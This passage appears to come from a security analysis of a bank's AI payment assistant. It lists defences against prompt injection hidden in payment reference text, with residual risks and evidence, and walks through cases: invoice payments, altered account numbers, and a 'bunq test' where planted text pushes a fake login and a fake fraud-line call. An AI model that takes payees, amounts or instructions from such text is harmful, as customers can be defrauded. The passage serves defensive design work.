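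| The model sees reference text only when a question needs it | The customer may ask what the payment was for | Expert judgement |
| Replies contain no links, images or program code | Plain text can still contain a scammer's phone number | Reasoning from how the attacks work |
| The assistant plans before it reads, and never takes a payee or amount from untrusted text | False text can still change an answer or influence a planned choice | Proof for a formal model, and laboratory tests |
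| The bank's own screen shows the payee, account number and amount before each payment | The customer may approve a fraudulent payment | Expert judgement |
| The app shows reference text as a quotation labelled "written by the sender" | The customer may believe it | Little direct evidence |

If the customer asks for the week's total spending, the assistant needs only amounts and dates. The second measure removes the risk with almost no loss of function, because the stranger's text never reaches the model.

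Paying a plumber's invoice is harder because the account number and the amount are in a document from outside, and the payment rule stops the assistant from using them. The bank could let the assistant choose a payee the customer has already saved, and have the customer enter the amount. For a new payee, the customer would have to enter the account number too. This prevents a planted instruction from redirecting the money without the customer's involvement, but if a criminal has changed the number on the invoice, the customer may copy the false number and approve the payment.

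The false login request in the bunq test needs a different limit. The bank can accept login details only on its own login screen, so nothing a customer types in the chat can open a session. But if the customer asks about the strange payment, the assistant may still display a payment reference with instructions to call a fake fraud department. Once the customer calls, the conversation takes place outside the app, where the bank's limits on the assistant don't apply.
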